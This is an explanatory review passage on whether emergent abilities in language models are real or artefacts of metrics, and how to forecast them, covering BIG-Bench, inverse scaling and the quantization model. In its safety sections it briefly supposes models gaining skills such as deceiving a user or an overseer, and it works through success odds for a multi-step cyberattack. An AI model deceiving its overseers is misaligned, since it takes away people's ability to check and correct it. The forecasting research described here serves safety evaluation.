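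The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps were a property of the models, they should appear under any sensible metric. To look for jumps, they used an "emergence score", which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of jumps that Wei compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent.

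These figures are suggestive, but the 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two metrics. If most tasks did, most jumps would appear under those metrics whatever the cause. The survey may also have missed some jumps because, according to Berti and colleagues, it counted a case only if the emergence score was above 100. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models would give an emergence score of 8.5.

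In the survey's one direct comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped in multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous metric. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

For the third test, the researchers set out to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any:

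- **Reconstruction.** They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a cutoff, performance jumped.
- **Classification.** They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to recognize handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but a jump appeared when the models had to get every character in a short sequence right.

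This is the cleanest of the three tests, because the researchers knew that the underlying progress was smooth. It shows that a metric can create a jump, but not whether a metric created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't ruling out emergent abilities in language models. They also warn that a few apparent jumps would probably occur by chance even if none were real, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

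### What users want from an answer

One of Wei's replies is that exact match often measures what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit wouldn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Many harms also depend on getting the whole task right. Malicious code that is 90 percent correct may not run at all, so the harm itself can have a threshold, as the metric does.

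Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the threshold metric, but when he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He replotted one of the jumps on a linear horizontal axis and it was still there, although some critics blame the logarithmic axis for the jumps. He grants that, in theory, the curve may look smooth with enough models of intermediate size, as others say, but a forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted the rise.

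### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Some tasks stay abrupt when the metric changes. In Wei's example, models write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the loss on the correct answers still has a large kink that breaks the trend from the smaller models. Berti and colleagues add modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation from French to English, where scores also rose sharply on metrics that give partial credit. The translation result is weaker than it looks because its metric was BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU is a sharp metric. A translation that shares no four-word sequence with the reference can score zero, however many single words it gets right.

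Other evidence comes from watching one model during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They tracked the probability of a single correct token, so L was 1 and p^L couldn't have created a jump. The probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The metric could still explain the jump, because probability is an exponential function of log-probability. A steady rise in log-probability from −7 to −1 takes the probability from 0.001 to 0.37, and most of that increase comes at the end. But they also found a change inside the model. Copying a few attention patterns (which control how much the model draws on each earlier token) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the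 gain.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar result for a model learning grammar. The jump was still clear under continuous versions of both accuracy measures. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that repeated training runs still split into separate clusters under a continuous metric.

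Most of these results concern training time, while forecasts usually concern model size. Berti and colleagues describe one experiment that does cover size, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how much models learned about the people in them. Gu's team found one abrupt transition as model size increased and another as the share of biographies increased, and both were visible in the loss.

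Berti and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who analyzed 12 benchmarks across thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of them. But their curves pool models from many developers. If each model family jumps at a different size, the pooled curve can still be smooth.

### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted each model's performance against its pretraining loss instead of its size. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

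On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues describe the pattern as

performance above chance = 0 if loss ≥ η, and f(loss) if loss < η

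where η is the threshold and f increases as loss falls. To test the mirage argument, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The turning point stayed where it was.

The Brier score had begun to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues explain why this wasn't progress on the task. Suppose a test has four options per question and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither uses any information about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability.

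Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result, which covers four tasks. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The curve was smooth, but most of it showed smaller models becoming less overconfident in their guesses.

People use "jump" to mean a sharp change or an unpredictable one, and Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence as both. Du's results are evidence of unpredictability, because scores from models above the threshold did not indicate what would happen below it. They are not strong evidence of sharpness, since the models improved gradually after the turning point.

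Knowing the threshold would help a forecaster, since loss is predictable, but small errors in the threshold would cause large errors in the predicted model size. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula with ample data, for example, a loss threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about 0.8 billion parameters, and a threshold of 2.1 to about 2 billion. These aren't the sizes at which Du's models reached the threshold. Du and colleagues note that losses from models trained on different text aren't directly comparable.

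### Probability that moves among the wrong answers

A continuous metric can also be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Evaluators usually compute accuracy in three stages:

1. They take the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
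2. They divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
3. They mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly each of these quantities correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. After the second stage, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. That share changed little with the Brier score and fell further with accuracy.

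Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose the correct option on a four-option question gets 40 percent of the total probability the model gives to the options. The model is right if the other three get 20 percent each, but wrong if one of them gets the remaining 60 percent. A larger model can therefore miss a question that a smaller one got right, even if it gives the correct option a higher raw probability. For example, suppose the raw probability of the correct option doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but that of one wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05. If the other options have negligible probability, the correct option's share falls from 67 to 44 percent, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

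These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope that such forecasts could work. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

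This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice that continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting. A metric can look smooth on a graph of a few models without being predictable. The Brier score is continuous and removed LaMDA's jumps, but on these benchmarks it was no easier to predict from compute than the correct option's share was.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Most researchers now think the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in how a model works.

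*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested and mentions only the mirage argument against it. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats metrics as the first of several checks. A claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds across separate groups of easy and hard questions, different prompts, and measures of the model's internal mechanisms.

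Evidence from inside a network can also be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many small parts of a network developed gradually but together produced a sharp change in behavior. Krakauer and colleagues define emergence by new internal organization, so they don't require a jump. On their view, a curve's shape, whether smooth or abrupt, is not enough to decide whether an ability is emergent.

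### What the argument settles for safety

The mirage argument gives forecasters a good reason to check other metrics when a threshold score is flat, but to predict a danger they would need to pick the smooth metric before the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues started with tasks that had already jumped and then looked for metrics under which they hadn't. With dozens of metrics to choose from, someone will often find one that looks smooth in hindsight. A forecaster in 2026 who is worried about a behavior that no model has shown yet has no jump to test metrics against, and for some behaviors, such as deceiving a user, it isn't clear what partial progress would look like.

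The forecaster also has to convert the smooth metric back into the probability of the harmful event. Suppose a cyberattack requires 20 steps to all succeed, and a forecaster expects the next model to complete each step 90 percent of the time, give or take 2 points. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete attack is 12 percent, with a range from 8 to 19 percent. An uncertainty of 2 points in the smooth metric therefore produces a range whose top is more than twice its bottom. The steps may also not be independent, since a model that notices its mistakes can fix them. The forecaster therefore has to base the conversion on data from complete attacks, and this data is scarce while success is rare.

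The point about small test sets may be the most useful one for safety. A model that completes each of the 20 steps 70 percent of the time will finish the whole attack about once in 1,250 attempts, so an evaluation with 100 attempts will usually record no successes. But an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Finally, the argument can explain the shape of a trend but not a change in its direction. When p rises, p^L rises too, so switching between them can sharpen or flatten a curve but can't turn a fall into a rise. Wei gives an example with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse this way than when they answer directly, while large models do much better. Unlike a removable interaction, this crossover remains under any order-preserving change of scale.

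Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can fall while the probability of the correct option rises, as in the example above, only because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster who sees a trend reverse therefore has to look for a second process with the opposite effect.

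## Opposite trends in easy and hard questions

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. People find most of the winning tasks easy. One, NeQA, adds "not" after "is" in ordinary quiz questions, which changes the right answer. Another requires the model to end a famous quotation in an unusual way, but larger models more often gave the usual ending.

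On several of these tasks, the trend later proved U-shaped, with performance recovering in Google's PaLM models. Wei, who led the PaLM tests, suggested that such tasks contain a *distractor task*, an easier task that models learn first. On NeQA, the smallest models guess. Mid-sized models answer as if the "not" weren't there, so they score below chance, and the largest models take the "not" into account. On a prompt injection task, where the model should ignore instructions inside its input, performance instead improved at first and then declined.

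The contest tested models from GPT-2 to an early GPT-4, so its tasks are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. But the distractor idea has since also helped explain why the average score on a test can stay flat before rising, even as compute grows a hundredfold during the flat period.

### A flat average with movement inside it

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tests where others had reported emergent abilities. The largest was MMLU, with 14,042 questions. They scored the models with a continuous metric, the target-conditioned Brier score:

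score = −(1/K) Σ (p_t − 1)²

K is the number of answers, and p_t is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives the listed options. A perfect score is 0. A model that gives four options 25 percent each scores −0.56, and one that gives a wrong option 100 percent scores −1. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options.

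Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty, which they measured as each question's average score among all the models below a compute threshold. They chose the threshold by eye as the amount of compute at which average accuracy starts to climb. For MMLU, this was about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, or a twentieth of what Chinchilla used. They split the sorted questions into ten equal groups and plotted each group's score against compute.

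The average was flat below the threshold because opposite trends in the hard and easy questions roughly canceled out. As scale increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U shape, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again. Once scores on the easy questions stopped falling, both groups improved and the average climbed. The pattern below the threshold is a crossover interaction, since scale raises one group's score while lowering the other's.

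Wu and Lo suggest distractor tasks as an explanation for the trend on hard questions. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy, and small models gave it an average probability of only 18 percent. They gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". But they also gave 29 percent to "cold to hot ever", which a missed negation doesn't explain.

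For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to *double descent*, a pattern in which a neural network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The usual account is that mid-sized networks become oversensitive to noise in their training data, while larger networks can fit the data in many ways and end up with better fits. They base this explanation on the similar shape of the curves, which is weak evidence of a shared cause.

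The pattern also varied between tests. On a set of questions in Persian, the average score rose smoothly under the new metric, so there was no jump left to explain. On a test of analogies, performance on the easiest group of questions was still declining at the threshold.

### The Slice-and-Sandwich forecast

If the groups move while the average is flat, a forecaster might be able to predict the jump from the groups. Wu and Lo call their method for this Slice-and-Sandwich. It has five steps:

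1. Keep only the models below the threshold.
2. Sort the questions by difficulty into three equal groups.
3. Fit a curve to the easy group's score as a function of log compute, and another to the hard group's. The easy curve is a polynomial of degree 5, which can bend several times. The hard curve is a polynomial of degree 2, a parabola.
4. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them. The medium group usually lies between the other two, so the method leaves it out.
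5. Convert the predicted score into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the small models and a constant that matches their average accuracy.

The paper compared Slice-and-Sandwich with a common baseline that fits accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and levels off. When all the data come from the flat part, they don't show where the climb begins. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise that the sigmoid missed. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On the analogies test, the sigmoid predicted a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise but overshot somewhat.

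This result is promising, but the choice of curves favored it. A parabola that has turned upward rises faster and faster, so the method will predict a jump whenever the hard group has passed its low point. It will also eventually predict an accuracy above 100 percent. Researchers would have to run it on tests where the hard group turned upward but the average stayed flat to find out how often it raises false alarms.

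Wu and Lo also knew the outcome when they set up the forecast. They placed the threshold where they could see the jump, and they chose the degrees of the polynomials to suit the shapes they had observed. Their own checks show that these choices matter:

- **Degree of the polynomial.** Degree 7 for the easy group, or degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group, gave poor forecasts. Degree 3 for the easy group worked on MMLU and arithmetic but was too flat on the Persian questions.
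- **Earlier cutoff.** On MMLU, the degree-5 version failed when they dropped the models nearest the threshold, which lowered the cutoff by 37 percent in compute.

The earlier cutoff is more worrying for safety. Developers often increase compute by much more than that between generations, so a forecast that needs models just short of the jump may come too late to be useful. A fair evaluation would fix the degrees and the cutoff in advance, then apply the method to a test where scores haven't jumped yet.

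### Whether sorting creates the pattern

The curves have a deeper problem, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty using the same small models whose trends they then plotted. If a small model happens to favor the right option on a question, that question looks easier and the model looks better on easy questions. Changes in confidence could then make scores on easy and hard questions diverge even if no model could answer better than chance.

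Suppose three models know nothing about a test with four options per question. Each has a favorite option on every question, perhaps because of where it stands in the list, and the models share the same favorites. The favorite is right a quarter of the time. The models differ only in how much probability they give it, with the rest split evenly:

| Model | Probability of favorite | Score where favorite is right | Score where favorite is wrong | Average score |
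|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Medium | 70% | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.63 |
| Large | 40% | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.57 |

Sorting by average score would label the questions where the favorite is right "easy" and the others "hard". The easy group's score rises and then falls while the hard group's falls and then rises, so the average hardly changes. Wu and Lo found this pattern below their threshold, and here it comes entirely from confidence that grows and then shrinks.

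Some of Wu and Lo's examples fit this account. They print twelve MMLU questions with the answers of three Pythia models. The 160-million-parameter model gave its top option a probability between 43 and 82 percent, while the one-billion-parameter model never gave any option more than 37 percent. The larger model therefore did worse where the smaller one's top option was right and often did better where it was wrong. On a question about which product comes from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" rose from 37 percent in the smallest of the three models to 71 percent in the middle one, then fell to 32 percent in the largest. Wu and Lo picked these questions as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

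The difficulty labels also look odd, because few people would call this question from the easiest group easier than this one from the hardest. The first is about what share of Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935, and the second is about how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80 percent. On the Social Security question, small models assigned the four options probabilities of 44, 30, 17 and 9 percent, in the order listed, and the first option was correct.

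Sorting doesn't always produce opposing curves. When Wu and Lo applied the same sorting to three tests on which models improve steadily, the curves didn't appear. But small models already do better than chance on tests like these, so sorting picks up real differences in difficulty. The risk of a false pattern is greatest where models are close to guessing, which is also where people report emergent abilities.

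Two other checks gave mixed results. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, the easy group's trend kept its shape, but the hard group's accuracy fell to nearly zero and stayed there. They see accuracy below chance as a sign of distractors, although sorting by accuracy will always put the questions that small models miss in the hardest group. When they used the correct option's raw probability instead of its share among the listed options, the declines disappeared on arithmetic and on the Persian questions. They attribute this to models giving every listed option a raw probability near zero on hard questions, so that score can't distinguish a guess from a preference for a wrong answer.

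Researchers could use a random answer key to measure how much of the pattern comes from sorting. They would pick a random option on each question, call it correct, and repeat the sorting and plotting with the models' saved answers. Because the key is random, any U-shaped curve that appears must come from sorting and confidence. If the curves with the real key are much stronger, the difference reflects something about the questions. Sorting with half of the models and plotting the other half would be a weaker check, because it removes the luck of individual models but not the biases they share.

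This objection doesn't apply to the rise above the threshold, because the models above it weren't used to sort the questions. The dispute is about the trends below the threshold, where a forecaster would need the signal.

### Newer evidence of opposite trends

Sorting questions without using the right answers avoids most of this problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, grouped MMLU questions by how long one model, Qwen3 32B, reasoned about them. They then asked how consistent the errors of Qwen3 models of different sizes were. They collected 30 answers per question and split the error into two parts:

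error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Larger models had lower error in every group of questions, and their error fell fastest on the hardest ones. But as models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy, and one of their graphs is also compatible with no change.

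A model's errors can become less consistent even as their variance falls. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08. The error falls from 0.40 to 0.18, but variance's share of it rises from 25 to 44 percent. In general, if bias² shrinks as N^−b and variance as N^−v, where N is model size, the ratio of variance to bias² changes as N^(b−v). Errors therefore become less consistent whenever variance shrinks more slowly than bias². In Qwen3, bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

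Averaging several attempts is a safeguard that reduces variance but not bias, so it helps most when errors are inconsistent. In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt, so averaging isn't always possible.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a clear right answer, and they warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model toward a badly specified objective. Qwen3 32B was the largest model in the size comparison, so the trend may not extend to much larger ones.

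Models that read images offer examples in which accuracy itself falls. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions each. Overall accuracy mostly rose with size, but accuracy on some subtasks fell. Here are the results for the Qwen3-VL family on MMT-Bench, a broad test of visual understanding that includes 100 questions about autonomous driving:

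| Qwen3-VL model | Accuracy on all of MMT-Bench | Lead over the 235B model on driving questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 60.2% | 19 points |
| 4B | 67.3% | 14 points |
| 8B | 68.5% | 17 points |
| 30B | 69.7% | 23 points |
| 32B | 71.7% | 16 points |
| 235B | 73.3% | 0 |

The largest model scores highest overall but lowest on the driving questions. Those questions make up only 3.2 percent of the test, so a 19-point drop on them lowers the overall score by 0.6 points, and gains on other questions easily offset that.

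Saxena and colleagues looked for inverse scaling by comparing every pair of models within a family on every subtask with at least 20 questions. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger model got right. A difference of 5 or more counted as inverse scaling. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, spread over 171 combinations of family and subtask. In 87 percent of those combinations, accuracy rose and fell as model size increased instead of falling steadily.

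Many of the 375 cases are probably noise. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, a fairly typical number for the weaker cases, the smaller one will lead by at least 5 about one time in six. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 16 cases remained statistically significant, while the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. In three of the families, the smallest model led the largest by 5 or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

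When the models were asked to reason step by step, 96 of the 375 cases remained. Some of the other gaps would probably have shrunk in any repeat of the test, because the researchers had selected cases with large gaps. The models in a family also differ in more than size. Some use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token, and some have different vision components or training data. So the study is good evidence that a developer's larger model can be worse at something than its smaller one, but weaker evidence that size is the reason.

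Long answers are another possible reason. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 standard benchmark problems to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 problems, or 7.7 percent, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by 28 points on average. Hakim suspected that the large models were talking themselves into errors, and asked seven of the models to answer the same problems briefly:

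| Instructions | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

Shorter answers removed two-thirds of the gap. On the math and science problems, the large models moved ahead. Hakim regards two-thirds as an upper bound because the large models in this experiment started with unusually large gaps.

The 7.7 percent is also uncertain. Hakim counts 11 large models, but the published list has only four with 70 billion parameters or more. With either count, one model's answer changes the large models' average on a problem by at least 9 points. A gap of 5 points was enough to label a problem inverse, so many problems would get that label by chance alone.

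The answer format may account for part of the improvement. The brief prompt asked for a letter, but the standard multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The scoring software marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear answer. On BoolQ, the one benchmark whose standard prompt already asked for "Yes" or "No", the brief prompt didn't narrow the gap. Long reasoning can also lower accuracy by itself, but Hakim would have to ask for the same answer format in both conditions to isolate that effect.

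### Whether the same questions keep getting worse

Splitting an average helps a forecaster only if the group that worsens with scale among small models is still the one to monitor in larger models. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) provides a rare test of this on individual items. The items are 50 artificial worlds, each a set of variables with known causes. In every world, raising X raises Y, but a hidden factor makes the two move in opposite directions in ordinary observations. Xun trained small transformers on data from such worlds, showed them a mixture of observations and experimental results, and asked what would happen to Y if someone set X to a given value. A model has the direction right if its predictions for Y rise with X.

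A model with 25 million parameters got the direction backward in 19 of the 50 worlds (38 percent). A model with 930 million parameters did so in 14 of the 44 worlds where its answers were readable (32 percent). From those two rates alone, little seems to have changed.

Results in individual worlds differed greatly between the small and large models. When Xun retrained the small model from a different random start, the slopes in the 50 worlds correlated at +0.87 with those from the first run. The correlation between the small and large models was +0.08. Of the 17 worlds that the small model got backward and for which the large model gave readable answers, the large model got 6 backward. Chance alone would give 17 × 14/44, or about 5.4, so the small model's failures were almost useless for predicting the large model's.

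Part of this drop may be noise. The large model's slopes were less than half the size of the small model's, relative to the true effects, so random variation affects them more. The correlation between two noisy measures can't normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a second run of the large model had a correlation of only 0.2 with the first, for example, the highest expected correlation between the two sizes would be √(0.87 × 0.2), or 0.42. A repeat run at the larger size would show how much of the drop is due to noise. Xun also used a lower learning rate for the large model, and artificial worlds may behave differently from questions in ordinary language.

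Trends in broad categories may be more persistent than trends in individual questions. Saxena and colleagues found inverse scaling in reasoning about several views of a scene in all four model families, which is hard to attribute to chance on single questions. But scores in other categories fluctuated. On engineering questions about the mechanics of materials, the InternVL models scored 28 percent at the smallest size, rose unevenly to 62 percent at 38 billion parameters, and fell back to 28 percent at 241 billion. That subtask has only 29 questions, so each one changes the score by more than 3 percentage points.

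Slice-and-Sandwich depends on this stability, because it sorts the questions once, using small models, and assumes the groups will still behave differently in large ones. If the questions' order of difficulty changes as models grow, each group becomes a mixture of easy and hard questions, and its trend moves toward the overall average. Groups that researchers can define without using model results, such as questions that contain a negation or require several images, at least keep the same members at every model size.

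## Smooth averages made of abrupt jumps

An average across skills can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, since the skills may appear at different scales. Averaging over repeated training runs can have the same effect, because chance events during training lead some models to learn a skill and others not to.

### The average as a distribution of thresholds

Suppose that a skill scores 0 until scale reaches some threshold and 1 from then on. Call the threshold of skill i T_i. At scale x, the average over all skills is the share whose thresholds the model has passed:

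average(x) = share of skills with T_i ≤ x = F(x)

F is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its slope at x is the density of thresholds there, so the average rises faster where thresholds are denser. The average jumps only if many skills have nearly the same threshold, or if one skill has a large weight in the average.

For example, let 1,000 skills have thresholds that follow a bell curve on the logarithm of training compute, with a mean of 10^24 FLOPs and a standard deviation of one factor of ten:

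| Training compute (FLOPs) | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of skills learned | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

Each skill goes from absent to complete at a single compute threshold, but moves the average by only 0.1 percentage points. Swapping the thresholds of any two skills leaves the curve unchanged, so a forecaster could correctly predict the average at 10^25 FLOPs without knowing which 340 skills would appear between 10^24 and 10^25.

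The average does provide a base rate, since about 40 percent of the skills still missing at 10^23 FLOPs appear by 10^24. That figure is a fair estimate of the chance that a dangerous skill appears in the same range only if the skill resembles a random draw from the list. If the skill is seldom needed to predict the training text, its threshold is probably higher than most.

But the same smooth average would result if all 1,000 skills improved gradually together, so it is not evidence of hidden jumps. The two cases differ in the variance between skills. When the average is 50 percent, the variance is 0.25 if skills are abrupt, because each scores 0 or 1, and zero if they are gradual, because all score 0.5. Researchers therefore need scores for individual skills, preferably on a continuous metric, since exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt.

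### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why loss follows a power law. They suppose that a language model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called *quanta*, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a method for adding numbers. Some quanta help predict many more tokens than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

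The derivation has four steps:

1. Rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token, and let the frequency of the skill at rank k be p_k = c/k^(a+1), where c and a are positive constants.
2. Suppose that a missing skill adds the same extra loss, d, to every token that needs it.
3. A model with the first n skills then has an excess loss of d times the sum of p_k over all ranks above n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives about (dc/a) n^−a.
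4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, so the excess loss is proportional to N^−a.

This is the power law from the first section, and it comes entirely from jumps. Learning one more skill removes about a/n of the remaining excess loss. If a is 0.35 and the model already has 1,000 skills, that is 0.035 percent, far too little to notice on a graph.

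The same reasoning applies to data. If a model must see a skill used a fixed number of times to learn it, then learning a skill at ten times the rank takes 10^(a+1) times as much data, or about 22 times as much when a is 0.35. Excess loss then falls with data as a power law with exponent a/(a+1), which is 0.26 in this example.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial data where they knew the skills. They made 500 small tasks, each of which required the network to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The task at rank k appeared with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4. As they increased the size of the networks or the amount of training data, average loss fell roughly as a power law, while loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The curves for network size were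 noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting point affects which tasks it learns.

Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. The losses also didn't fall into the two clusters expected if every token depended on one skill, with one cluster for tokens whose skill the model had learned and one for the rest. The researchers call the tokens that improved at several sizes *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that each one draws on several skills. But they had only one model of each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

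They also tried to count the skills in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those whose losses would respond to similar changes in the model's weights. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group sizes fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on log-log axes, and the measured slope was −1.24. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly.

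Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption, and say it might be simpler to treat progress as smooth throughout. Later theories have kept some of the model and changed the rest:

- *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a theory of how data cluster. In that theory, networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel, which weakens the link to emergent abilities.
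- *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training time. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. This seems closer to published exponents, although it also fails in some cases.

If the quantization model is roughly right, a forecaster could predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. That might work for arithmetic, where the forecaster can count the sums in the text. It would be much harder for a skill such as deceiving an overseer, because nobody knows which tokens that skill would help predict.

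### Hidden jumps within a training run

If most tokens depend on several skills, the loss on a single token is itself an average that can hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced a method called POLCA to take it apart. Training moves a model's weights through a space with millions of dimensions, and POLCA estimates how much of each change in loss came from movement in each of a small number of directions. It works as follows:

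1. At regular points in training, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and keep those that are at right angles to the ones already chosen.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate the change in loss between two checkpoints as gm + hm²/2. Here m is how far the weights moved in that direction, g is the slope of the token's loss and h is its curvature.
3. Discard directions in which the average loss rose over the whole run, since these mostly reflect weights swinging back and forth.
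4. Add up the changes over time to get a curve for each token in each direction, discard the curves that rose, and group tokens whose remaining curves have similar shapes.

Suppose a token's loss falls by 0.1 between two checkpoints. Movement in one direction may have lowered it by 0.4 while movement in another raised it by 0.3, and the ordinary loss curve would show only the difference.

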